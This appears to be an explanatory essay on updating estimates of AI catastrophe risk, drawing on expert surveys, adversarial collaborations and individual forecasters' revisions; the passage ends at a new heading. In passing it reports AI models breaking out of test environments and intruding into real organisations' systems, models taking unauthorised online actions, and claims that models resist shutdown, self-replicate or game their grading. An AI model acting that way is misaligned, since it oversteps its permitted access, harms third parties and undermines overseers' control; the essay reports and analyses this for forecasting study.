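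Suppose someone assigns 50% to AI staying limited, 40% to powerful AI staying under human control, and 10% to AI seizing power. She then reads an argument that people might hand over control gradually and willingly. She now needs a fourth possibility, even though she hasn't observed anything that rules out any of the first three. Its probability has to come from the others, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to take from each.

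A person can also learn a lot from a new argument that only connects facts she already knew. She may have known for years that companies train AI systems by rewarding answers that look good to graders, and that some systems can tell when people are testing them. Someone then points out that such training could reward a system for behaving well only during tests. Arguments would never move a perfect reasoner, because she would already have seen every consequence of her beliefs.

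One partial solution is to reserve some probability for possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. But nobody can say how probable a test result would be under an unspecified possibility, so there is no way to calculate the likelihood ratio. The direction of past surprises can also help. If most of the good arguments a person has met over five years raised her estimate, she should probably expect future ones to do the same and raise it now. But if her friends mainly send her alarming arguments, she should have expected to see many of them, and another should raise her estimate only if it is stronger than she would have expected them to find.

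Demanding strict consistency with earlier estimates can also be a mistake. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, and who says one in 10⁵⁰, then a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. Taken literally, her first answer implied less than a one-in-a-billion chance that she would ever reach the second. But she had learned nothing and was just making up very small numbers. Similarly, if someone once said 0.00002% and now finds 20% more reasonable, his old estimate implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of such a jump. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number, since the old one probably never came from careful Bayesian reasoning.

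## How much should news about AI capabilities change the estimate?

Most news about AI concerns capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. When a new model solves a famous mathematics problem, the result is evidence about how powerful AI will be in a few years. It may therefore be a reason to raise an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, even though it involved no harm or loss of control. How far the estimate should rise depends on how dangerous a person thinks such powerful AI would be.

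### Splitting the estimate by the pace of progress

A person can describe several scenarios for AI progress, exactly one of which will come true, and estimate the risk in each. With slow, middle and rapid progress, the overall estimate is

p(catastrophe) = p(slow) × p(catastrophe | slow) + p(middle) × p(catastrophe | middle) + p(rapid) × p(catastrophe | rapid).

News about AI capabilities mainly changes how likely each scenario is. The risk within each scenario depends more on how hard AI systems are to align, how well companies secure them, and how governments respond.

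In its 2026 survey of catastrophic risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about two such scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median probability of a ten-percent catastrophe caused by AI.

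| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median risk under rapid progress is 12.5 times higher for 2030 and five times higher for 2050 and 2100. The gap is probably smaller for the later dates because AI that progresses slowly until 2030 could still become dangerous afterwards.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a ten-percent catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Part of this difference may also come from what people count as caused by AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so they might blame AI for a war that would have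 happened anyway.

An imaginary expert who agrees with these medians might reach her estimate for 2050 as follows. The three scenario probabilities and the 2% risk under middle progress are assumptions.

| Progress by 2030 | Probability | Risk by 2050 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 1% | 0.40 points |
| Middle | 45% | 2% | 0.90 points |
| Rapid | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Total | 100% | | 2.05% |

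If she became certain of rapid progress, her estimate would rise from about 2% to 5%. News about capabilities could raise her estimate above 5% only if it also changed her view of how dangerous rapid progress would be.

Another person might give the scenarios the same probabilities but put the risk at 5% under slow progress, 20% under middle progress and 50% under rapid progress. His estimate is 18.5%. Learning for certain that progress will be rapid would raise it by 31.5 percentage points, to 50%, while hers would rise by about three points. Both would have learned the same thing, and both estimates would have grown to roughly two and a half times their earlier size.

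The example uses one imaginary expert because a group's median risks under each scenario do not always combine to give its median overall risk. Suppose three experts think slow and rapid progress are equally likely and are the only possibilities. The first puts the risk at 0% under slow progress and 4% under rapid progress, the second at 1% and 11%, and the third at 3% and 5%. Their overall estimates are 2%, 6% and 4%, with a median of 4%. But the median risks are 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, which average to 3%.

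### How the panel's expectations rose

In the spring of 2026, nine months after its first estimate, the panel again estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

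The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the change among people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The level that superforecasters most often chose as the likeliest outcome rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026.

These averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

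The question measured the size of AI's effect, not whether it would be good or bad, so we can't tell from it whether the panel's estimates of catastrophe also rose. Someone can become more confident that AI will transform society and remain optimistic about the result. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

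News that people already expected should change their estimates only slightly. In the same survey, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. An expert who had forecast 3.4 hours already expected a model about this good, so the main surprise was that it came more than seven months early.

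### Agreeing about progress but not about danger

People can come to agree about the pace of AI progress and still disagree about the danger. METR (2025) found this in a pilot survey that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become about three times faster before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both better algorithms and more computing power.

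The experts' median probability of acceleration was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so this one result would remove most of their disagreement. High scores on a test of day-long research tasks would change the estimates little, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

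The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of the world's energy use in a single year. The superforecasters' median estimates were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close.

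This is partly because the experts and superforecasters imagined different things. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about this and also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. With only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the exact medians could easily have been different, but the contrast between the two kinds of question is large.

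### Measuring how much a question matters

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate. Researchers can look for cruxes by asking people how likely an event is and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened. They can then calculate the estimate if the event doesn't happen, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current one.

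Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information of a question is the amount of uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of uncertainty, which takes more account of changes in very small probabilities than p(1 − p) does:

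−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Alice's uncertainty is now 0.500. It would rise to 0.593 after a yes and fall to 0.435 after a no, for a weighted average of 0.490, so learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average. Only an answer that settled whether the catastrophe happens could remove all of it.

An alarming event can have a low value of information if it is very unlikely. The median sceptic in the study would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they could expect to learn little from asking about it.

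### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Karger's project with 22 people was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts. They discussed the subject online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

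The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction and a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for a million years, so losing control to AI did not count by itself. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose a few to work on for about an hour each. The best crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the real world.

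Rosenberg and colleagues worked through this crux for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that the evaluators find these abilities | Risk now | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake's and Yael's estimates are 22.7 points apart. The gap would widen to about 30.3 points if evaluators found these abilities and narrow to about 19.2 if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues gave a positive finding a 22% chance, a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. On their own logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which they express as a gap of 21.48 points.

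Even this small convergence depends on using the compromise probability. At Yael's 31.5%, the average future gap equals today's, because she can't expect her estimate to fall on average. The pair would converge mainly if the abilities failed to appear, which Blake thinks is more likely than Yael does.

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that a single question is unlikely to settle a strong disagreement, since people who had such a question would already disagree less. Several questions together might narrow the disagreement more, but the participants did not give forecasts for combinations of events.

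Many popular topics were weak cruxes. Faster US economic growth by 2030 and a law requiring tests before AI models are released had no value of information for the median person in either group. AI's ability to solve new mathematics problems had little more. The median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if AI could do this by 2030 and 23.75% if it couldn't, while the median sceptic gave 0.12% and 0.10%. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem. If the participants predicted their own reactions well, few of them should have changed their estimates much in response.

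The questions that most affected the concerned group's estimate were mostly about how dangerous a given scenario would be, not how fast AI would progress. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most careful thinkers accepted would have lowered the group's median from 25% to 2%, while a war between major powers would have raised it to 40%. The sceptics cared more about whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely to exist, and the alignment solution would not have changed their median.

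### The same news can raise or lower an estimate

The participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event should raise or lower their estimates. For example, ten said that a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Such growth would probably require very powerful AI. Some saw it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others took it as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI.

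The concerned group also split over how they would react if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Some would worry more because dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. Others would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to find the problem, perhaps in time for governments to act.

Similarly, during the project, when GPT-4 had just come out, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. One might have expected the release to have the opposite effect. Three of the six cited the political response, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI development now seemed more likely.

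Yet concerned participants had often said that particular new policies would barely change their estimates, so people may be poor at predicting their own reactions. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. After ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate was 37% if AI were to kill large and growing numbers of people in two events. After about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, below their starting point. These forecasts are better evidence of which topics matter to people than of exactly how much an event would change their estimates.

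### Better questions from conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that make a final outcome more or less likely. Most interviews traced a path of increasingly serious warning signs towards human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each would change their probability of extinction.

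They then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The table shows how much of the superforecasters' uncertainty each answer would remove on average.

| Question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or free movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
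| How much revenue does deep learning earn by 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Does an effort to align superintelligence succeed? | Website | 0.28% |
| Do machines match human intelligence? | Website | 0.14% |

Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every question from the websites. These ratings come from only eight people, who had to judge very small probabilities quickly, so the ranking of individual questions is uncertain.

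The pace of progress was the subject of 48% of the websites' questions, compared with 36% of the interview questions. Alignment and actual harm from AI were the subject of 19% of the websites' questions and 40% of the interview questions. Someone who follows AI mainly through popular forecasting questions will therefore hear a lot about which scenario is coming and much less about how dangerous it would be.

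The most informative question combined a disaster with an ineffective response, which would be evidence of danger from both AI and human incompetence.

### Three developments of 2026

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

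This finding mainly supports the rapid scenario. Suppose the imaginary expert thinks such a finding is twice as probable under rapid progress as under slow or middle progress. Bayes' rule raises her probability of rapid progress from 15% to 26%, and her estimate of catastrophe by 2050 rises from about 2.1% to 2.4%. For the person who puts the risk under rapid progress at 50%, the estimate rises from 18.5% to 22.6%. Someone who already expected the speed-up, or who doubts that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended research, could reasonably change their estimate less.

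The finding could also change the risk under rapid progress. It might lower that risk if AI also speeds up safety research, or if outside assessments warn governments early. But Anthropic didn't publish most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can check less of the case. The panel's 5% already allows for the shorter time to prepare under rapid progress, so an expert who adopts that figure and then raises it for the same reason would count that effect twice.

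The second development was a series of break-ins by AI models during cybersecurity tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the incident alongside the Delphi experts' estimates of catastrophic harm. The estimates do not reflect the incident, because the experts gave them in late 2025.

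Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The company had found the incidents while reviewing records of its tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.

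The break-ins are some evidence of greater capability, but they matter more for the risk within each scenario. In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had made this untrue. The models also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released products. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about how released models behave, but they show that people can make serious mistakes when testing dangerous systems.

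The incidents also prompted new precautions. Anthropic urged other companies to review their own tests, and a month later its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes at Anthropic. The company also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

The net effect depends on how someone weighs the behaviour against the response. Suppose the expert's 5% risk under rapid progress comes from a 25% chance that AI systems seek power in harmful ways and a 20% chance that people then fail to stop them. If the incidents raise the 25% to 30%, the risk becomes 6%. If she also thinks the new precautions reduce the chance of failure to 15%, the risk falls to 4.5%, below her original 5%. But if the incidents instead convince her that companies are careless and she raises the chance of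 failure to 30%, the risk becomes 9%.

The third development was a US government order in June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Shortly before the order, the institute's panel had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The order did not count towards that forecast because both models had already been released.

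The order is evidence that at least one government will act quickly against a model it considers dangerous, which could lower the risk under rapid progress. The reduction is probably modest, because keeping foreigners from using a model does nothing to align it. The order also suggests that officials saw the models as unusually powerful, which makes rapid progress more likely.

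## What does it show when someone's number changes?

Someone who raises their p(doom) after an AI model breaks into a company may be responding to the break-in, but an estimate can also rise when the person has learned nothing new about AI. The table shows seven ways a hypothetical researcher's estimate could rise from 10% to 20%.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Companies report that their AI systems are resisting shutdown |
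| New argument | A colleague points out a route to catastrophe that follows from facts she already knew |
| Different method | She stops multiplying six steps together and estimates the total directly |
| Changed question | She used to answer for extinction by 2050 and now answers for disempowerment by 2100 |
| Less deference | Her inside view is still 30% and other people's estimate is still 5%, but she cuts the weight on theirs from 80% to 40% |
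| Social influence | She joins a team where everyone says 20% or more, and a lower answer feels awkward |
| Imprecise reporting | She said "10% to 20%" both times, and two journalists quoted different ends |

A changed question is the easiest cause to check, because the person can answer the old question again. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. The total chance of either outcome is 20% + 0.8 × 30%, or 44%. If one article quoted the 20% and a later one quoted the 44%, Alexander would seem to have more than doubled his estimate.

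A researcher who kept her calculations can also easily check the effect of a changed method by running last year's inputs through this year's method. It takes more thought to tell whether a new argument or new evidence changed her estimate. She could have accepted the argument a year earlier if she had heard it, but a new test result didn't exist then.

Deference and social influence are the hardest to tell apart, because both move a person's estimate towards other people's. With deference she treats their opinions as evidence, while with social influence she changes her answer to fit in. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both sceptics and concerned participants was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. They think this is probably because participants would assume that their peers had learned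 something surprising, but could not rule out conformity. Comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously would help tell the two apart.

Some revisions only correct mistakes. One sceptic in the same project raised a forecast to correct a typo. Copying errors can also make an estimate appear to change. Longterm Wiki gives 25% as the superforecasters' answer to Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty, but Carlsmith published a median of 58%. Anyone who took an earlier figure from one page and a later figure from the other would wrongly conclude that opinion had changed a lot.

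### From 3.38% to 17.42% in a year

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, put his p(doom) at 3.38% in June 2025. He raised it to about five times that in August 2026, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He has published enough of his working for others to analyze the change.

Both estimates start from a list of 11 claims by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Each claim, if true, gives some reason to doubt that AI will doom humanity. One is that AGI isn't coming soon, and another is that intelligence brings moral goodness with it. Robins gave the claims probabilities and combined them into an inside view, which was 37.5% in 2025.

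He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought doom very unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. Together, these discounts cut the estimate by 91%, to 3.38%.

By 2026 his inside view had risen to 42.22%. He dropped the first and third discounts and replaced the second with a weighted average that gave the superforecasters' median 60% of the weight. He described the old discount of 0.2 as giving the superforecasters 80%. The table shows his changes applied one at a time.

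| Change | Estimate afterwards | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None (2025 estimate) | 3.38% | |
| Raise the inside view to 42.22% | 3.80% | 0.4 points |
| Drop the discounts for failed predictions and unworried insiders | 8.44% | 4.6 points |
| Average with the superforecasters' 0.88% at 80% weight, instead of multiplying by 0.2 | 9.15% | 0.7 points |
| Cut the superforecasters' weight to 60% | 17.42% | 8.3 points |

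In this order, the higher inside view accounts for only 3% of the total rise of 14 points. If we change the method first, his old inside view of 37.5% gives an estimate of 15.5%, and raising the inside view then adds 1.9 points, or 13% of the total. The same increase adds more in the second calculation because the new method multiplies it by 0.4 instead of 0.09.

Neither order is more correct, but using ratios avoids most of the problem. The final estimate grew by a factor of about 5.2, and in either order the inside view contributed a factor of about 1.12 and the method about 4.6.

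So new evidence about AI explains roughly 3% to 13% of the rise, if we measure it by the change in his inside view. This measure is only approximate, because some of that change came from a vaguer shift in his opinions about moral philosophy, and some of the change in method was a response to events. He trusted superforecasters less because they had badly underestimated AI progress. It was also harder to describe insiders as unworried after over a thousand employees of AI companies asked governments to help slow AI development.

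That year's news had pushed his inside view in both directions. AI systems that hacked into other organisations made him doubt that intelligence brings moral goodness. But the reaction to those incidents made him more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous system in time, and he raised that probability from 20% to 30%. His picture of the future changed more than the five-point rise in his inside view suggests. His probability of narrowly escaping doom doubled, from 7.28% to 14.58%, while his probability of avoiding it by a wide margin fell from 55.18% to 43.20%.

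### What the two headline figures leave out

The first version of Robins's 2025 post gave a final estimate of 2.76%, based on an inside view of 30.6%. He then read a paper by Anthropic on misaligned AI agents and cut his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. This was a larger change of mind about AI than any he had in the following year. His inside view rose by about seven points, but after the discounts his final estimate rose by only 0.6 points, to 3.38%.

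In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (July 2025), Shapira questioned Robins about the three discounts. He objected that humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, and read out a warning about AI from a former director at the White House National Security Council, who presumably had access to secret information. Robins softened the discounts to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and his estimate rose from 3% to 8% during the conversation. His 2026 post nevertheless measures the rise to his new estimate from 3.38%, although from 8% the estimate only about doubled.

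Shapira said that going from 3% to 8% was like going from 50% to more than 90%. In terms of odds, it is like going from 50% to 74%, because both changes multiply the odds by 2.8. The full rise from 3.38% to 17.42% multiplies the odds by six, which would take someone from 50% to about 86%.

The 2025 method also contained two mistakes. Robins multiplied the probability by discounts he called "Bayes factors", but a Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds. Applying the same three discounts to the odds gives 5.1% instead of 3.38%. The discounts also overlap, since superforecasters already know that earlier predictions of doom failed and that most officials say little about AI, so multiplying all three counts some of the same reassuring evidence twice. Correcting these mistakes would have raised his estimate without any news or any change in whom he trusted.

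He told Shapira that his gut feeling had been about 3% before he did the calculation, and he denied choosing the discounts to match it. Even if he didn't choose them for that reason, he still judged the size of each one by feel. So when someone changes an estimate made this way, their gut feeling may have changed first.

The question changed slightly too. The 2025 figure was for doom by 2040. The 2026 figure is an average of an inside view of doom and the superforecasters' estimate of a ten-percent catastrophe by 2050, so it does not strictly describe either event. Robins also wrote that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging log-odds with the same weights would have given about 4.9%, a much less dramatic change.

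The 17.42% estimate is not necessarily worse than the 3.38% one. Robins had good reasons to drop at least some of the discounts, and he told readers that most of the rise came from his method. But a reader who already thought in 2025 that the discounts were too strong has little reason to worry more because Robins now agrees.

### Carlsmith, Hinton and Christiano

Joseph Carlsmith, who published much more of his working than most people do, raised his estimate of catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% in 2021 to more than 10% by May 2022. The probabilities he gave his six premises show that faster AI progress could not have been the whole reason. If he had become certain that advanced planning systems were feasible and changed nothing else, his estimate would have been 7.9%. If he had also become certain that developers would have strong incentives to build them, it would have been 9.9%. To pass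 10%, he had to become more pessimistic about a later premise or give more weight to catastrophes that the premises leave out.

Carlsmith later noticed that his 2021 figure didn't match his gut feelings, and some of the increase may have corrected for that. If the newer figure covers every kind of AI catastrophe, the increase is also smaller than it looks, because his 2021 figure for all of them would have been 6% or 7%.

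Geoffrey Hinton's public figure was 10% to 20% in both June 2024 and August 2026. But anyone who compared his 2024 inside view of more than 50% with his 2026 public range would report a steep fall.

The steady range doesn't show that his own view stayed the same, either. Suppose someone's own estimate is 50%, but they believe others estimate 5% and give the others' view 80% of the weight. Their combined estimate is 14%. If their own estimate rises to 70%, the combined estimate rises to 18%, which is still within the range of 10% to 20%.

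Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Public lists put Christiano's p(doom) at 50%, and readers may take his warning as a sign that he has become more pessimistic or as a restatement of that estimate.

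The right comparison is with his 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover, nearly all of it within ten years of someone building powerful AI. His new estimate instead has a fixed deadline in late 2029.

Expecting powerful AI sooner could explain the whole difference. Suppose that in 2023 he saw a 25% chance that powerful AI would arrive early enough to cause a takeover by late 2029, and a 22% chance that it would cause one by then if it did arrive that early. His estimate for a takeover by that date would have been 5.5%. If he now put the chance of such an early arrival at 80%, his estimate would be 17.6%, even though he considered powerful AI no more dangerous than before. Many people would call a 17.6% risk of takeover "high".

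Christiano also gave a reason that concerns the danger itself. He said that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. So he may have raised his estimate of the danger as well as expecting it sooner, but the word "high" doesn't show by how much.

### How a sceptical mathematician came to worry

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician and Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers describes a change of mind without giving before-and-after probabilities. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks this was the sort of first objection to which people in the field already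 had standard replies.

Several of the causes in the table above contributed. Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and he invited Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers accepted partly because he didn't know how worried he should be and thought he ought to find out. At a conference dinner, another mathematician who had moved into AI safety gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He read it within 24 hours and thought it was better than he expected. He had also learned disturbing details about the AI break-in at Hugging Face.

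People worried about AI risk had chosen much of what Gowers read. But he had resisted reading about the subject because he feared that taking it seriously would impose moral duties on him, so he was not looking for a reason to worry. His interest is some evidence that the arguments hold up when a very able outsider first examines them, but it isn't independent evidence for their conclusion. He writes that he finds it hard to separate his own ideas from what he has read, and that many other people have probably had the same thoughts. He also says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

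### Estimates that fell

People who follow AI risk also revise their estimates downwards. Six of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did so, and Rosenberg and colleagues published the reasons five of them gave.

Three participants mentioned the political response to AI, but they had learned different things from it. One went from 60% to 30% after seeing public attitudes change and leading figures sign a joint warning. Another had already expected people to take the risk seriously, and lowered the estimate only from 25% to 20% when the response was even better than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, partly to correct for having mostly left it out of the original estimate.

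The fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which this project did not count as existential catastrophe by itself. This participant's number fell, but their fear of losing control to AI may not have eased.

Few of these reasons came from the sceptics' arguments, and debate had changed few minds in the 2022 tournament too.

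### An audience before and after a talk

Argument can have a larger effect on people who are new to the subject. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

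Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

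The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because the median can only jump from one range to another. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Rose | Fell | Average change |
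|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people who were already more worried. The most natural explanation is that familiar arguments have less effect because people have already taken them into account. People who know a subject well may also be more set in their views. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

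The 89 people in the audience had chosen to attend an event based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they presumably expected to hear a case for danger. If they were consistent, their estimates already allowed for that case and would change only if it was stronger or weaker than expected. It may have been stronger, but they all heard the same talk, so their responses are one test of the audience's expectations, not 89 separate tests.

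Soares and Kestin also found that people became more confident, especially those whose estimates rose, and they take this as further evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. A persuasive speaker could have the same effect even with an unsound case. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the talk, even in an anonymous survey. No comparison group heard a different talk, and the second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. The study is good evidence that an hour of argument can move newcomers' estimates by ten points or more, but it can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate.

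### What an outsider can infer from a revision

A reader who sees a revised number can ask a few questions before giving it any weight:

- Do the old and new numbers cover the same outcome, deadline and conditions?
- Is each one an inside view, or does it allow for other people's opinions?
- What would the old method give with today's information?
- What had the person expected to happen by now?
- Did the person learn something that the reader doesn't already know?

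The last question matters most to someone deciding whether to change their estimate. Suppose a reader's estimate is 5%, and ten public figures each double their odds of catastrophe in the same month. If each had made a separate discovery that justified doubling the odds, the reader's odds should double ten times, raising the estimate to about 98%. If all ten were responding to a single break-in that the reader had missed, the reader's odds should double once, raising the estimate to 9.5%. A reader who had already taken the break-in into account should stay at about 5%.

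The ten people may also be responding to each other. Suppose one researcher reads a worrying paper and raises her estimate, and a colleague who hasn't read it notices the change and raises his. If she then treats his revision as confirmation and raises hers again, she has counted the same paper twice. This could easily happen among people like the participants in the adversarial collaboration, who expected to learn a lot from their peers' changes of mind.

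The revisions that outsiders hear about are also a biased sample, because a large change makes a better podcast title ("His P(Doom) Doubles At The End") than an unchanged estimate. Shapira called Robins's change one of the biggest he had seen on his show, so most of his other guests must have changed their estimates less.

A revised estimate is more informative when it is based on evidence the reader hasn't seen. METR's staff examined evidence about Anthropic's progress that the company did not publish, so outsiders could learn something from a change in their estimates that they couldn't learn from the public report. An expert's reaction to public news can also help a reader who lacks the knowledge to interpret it. In either case, the reader needs to know why the expert's estimate changed. Unpublished evidence that AI is improving faster bears mainly on when a danger might arrive, while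 evidence that a system had tried to escape its developers' control would bear more directly on how dangerous the system is.

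## How should an estimate be stated, and what can be decided with it?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly estimated that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. In response, several writers argued that he should not have given a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people would assume a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science was an expert estimate backed by evidence. Hubinger could have warned them without giving a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign".

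### Can a government justify acting on the number?

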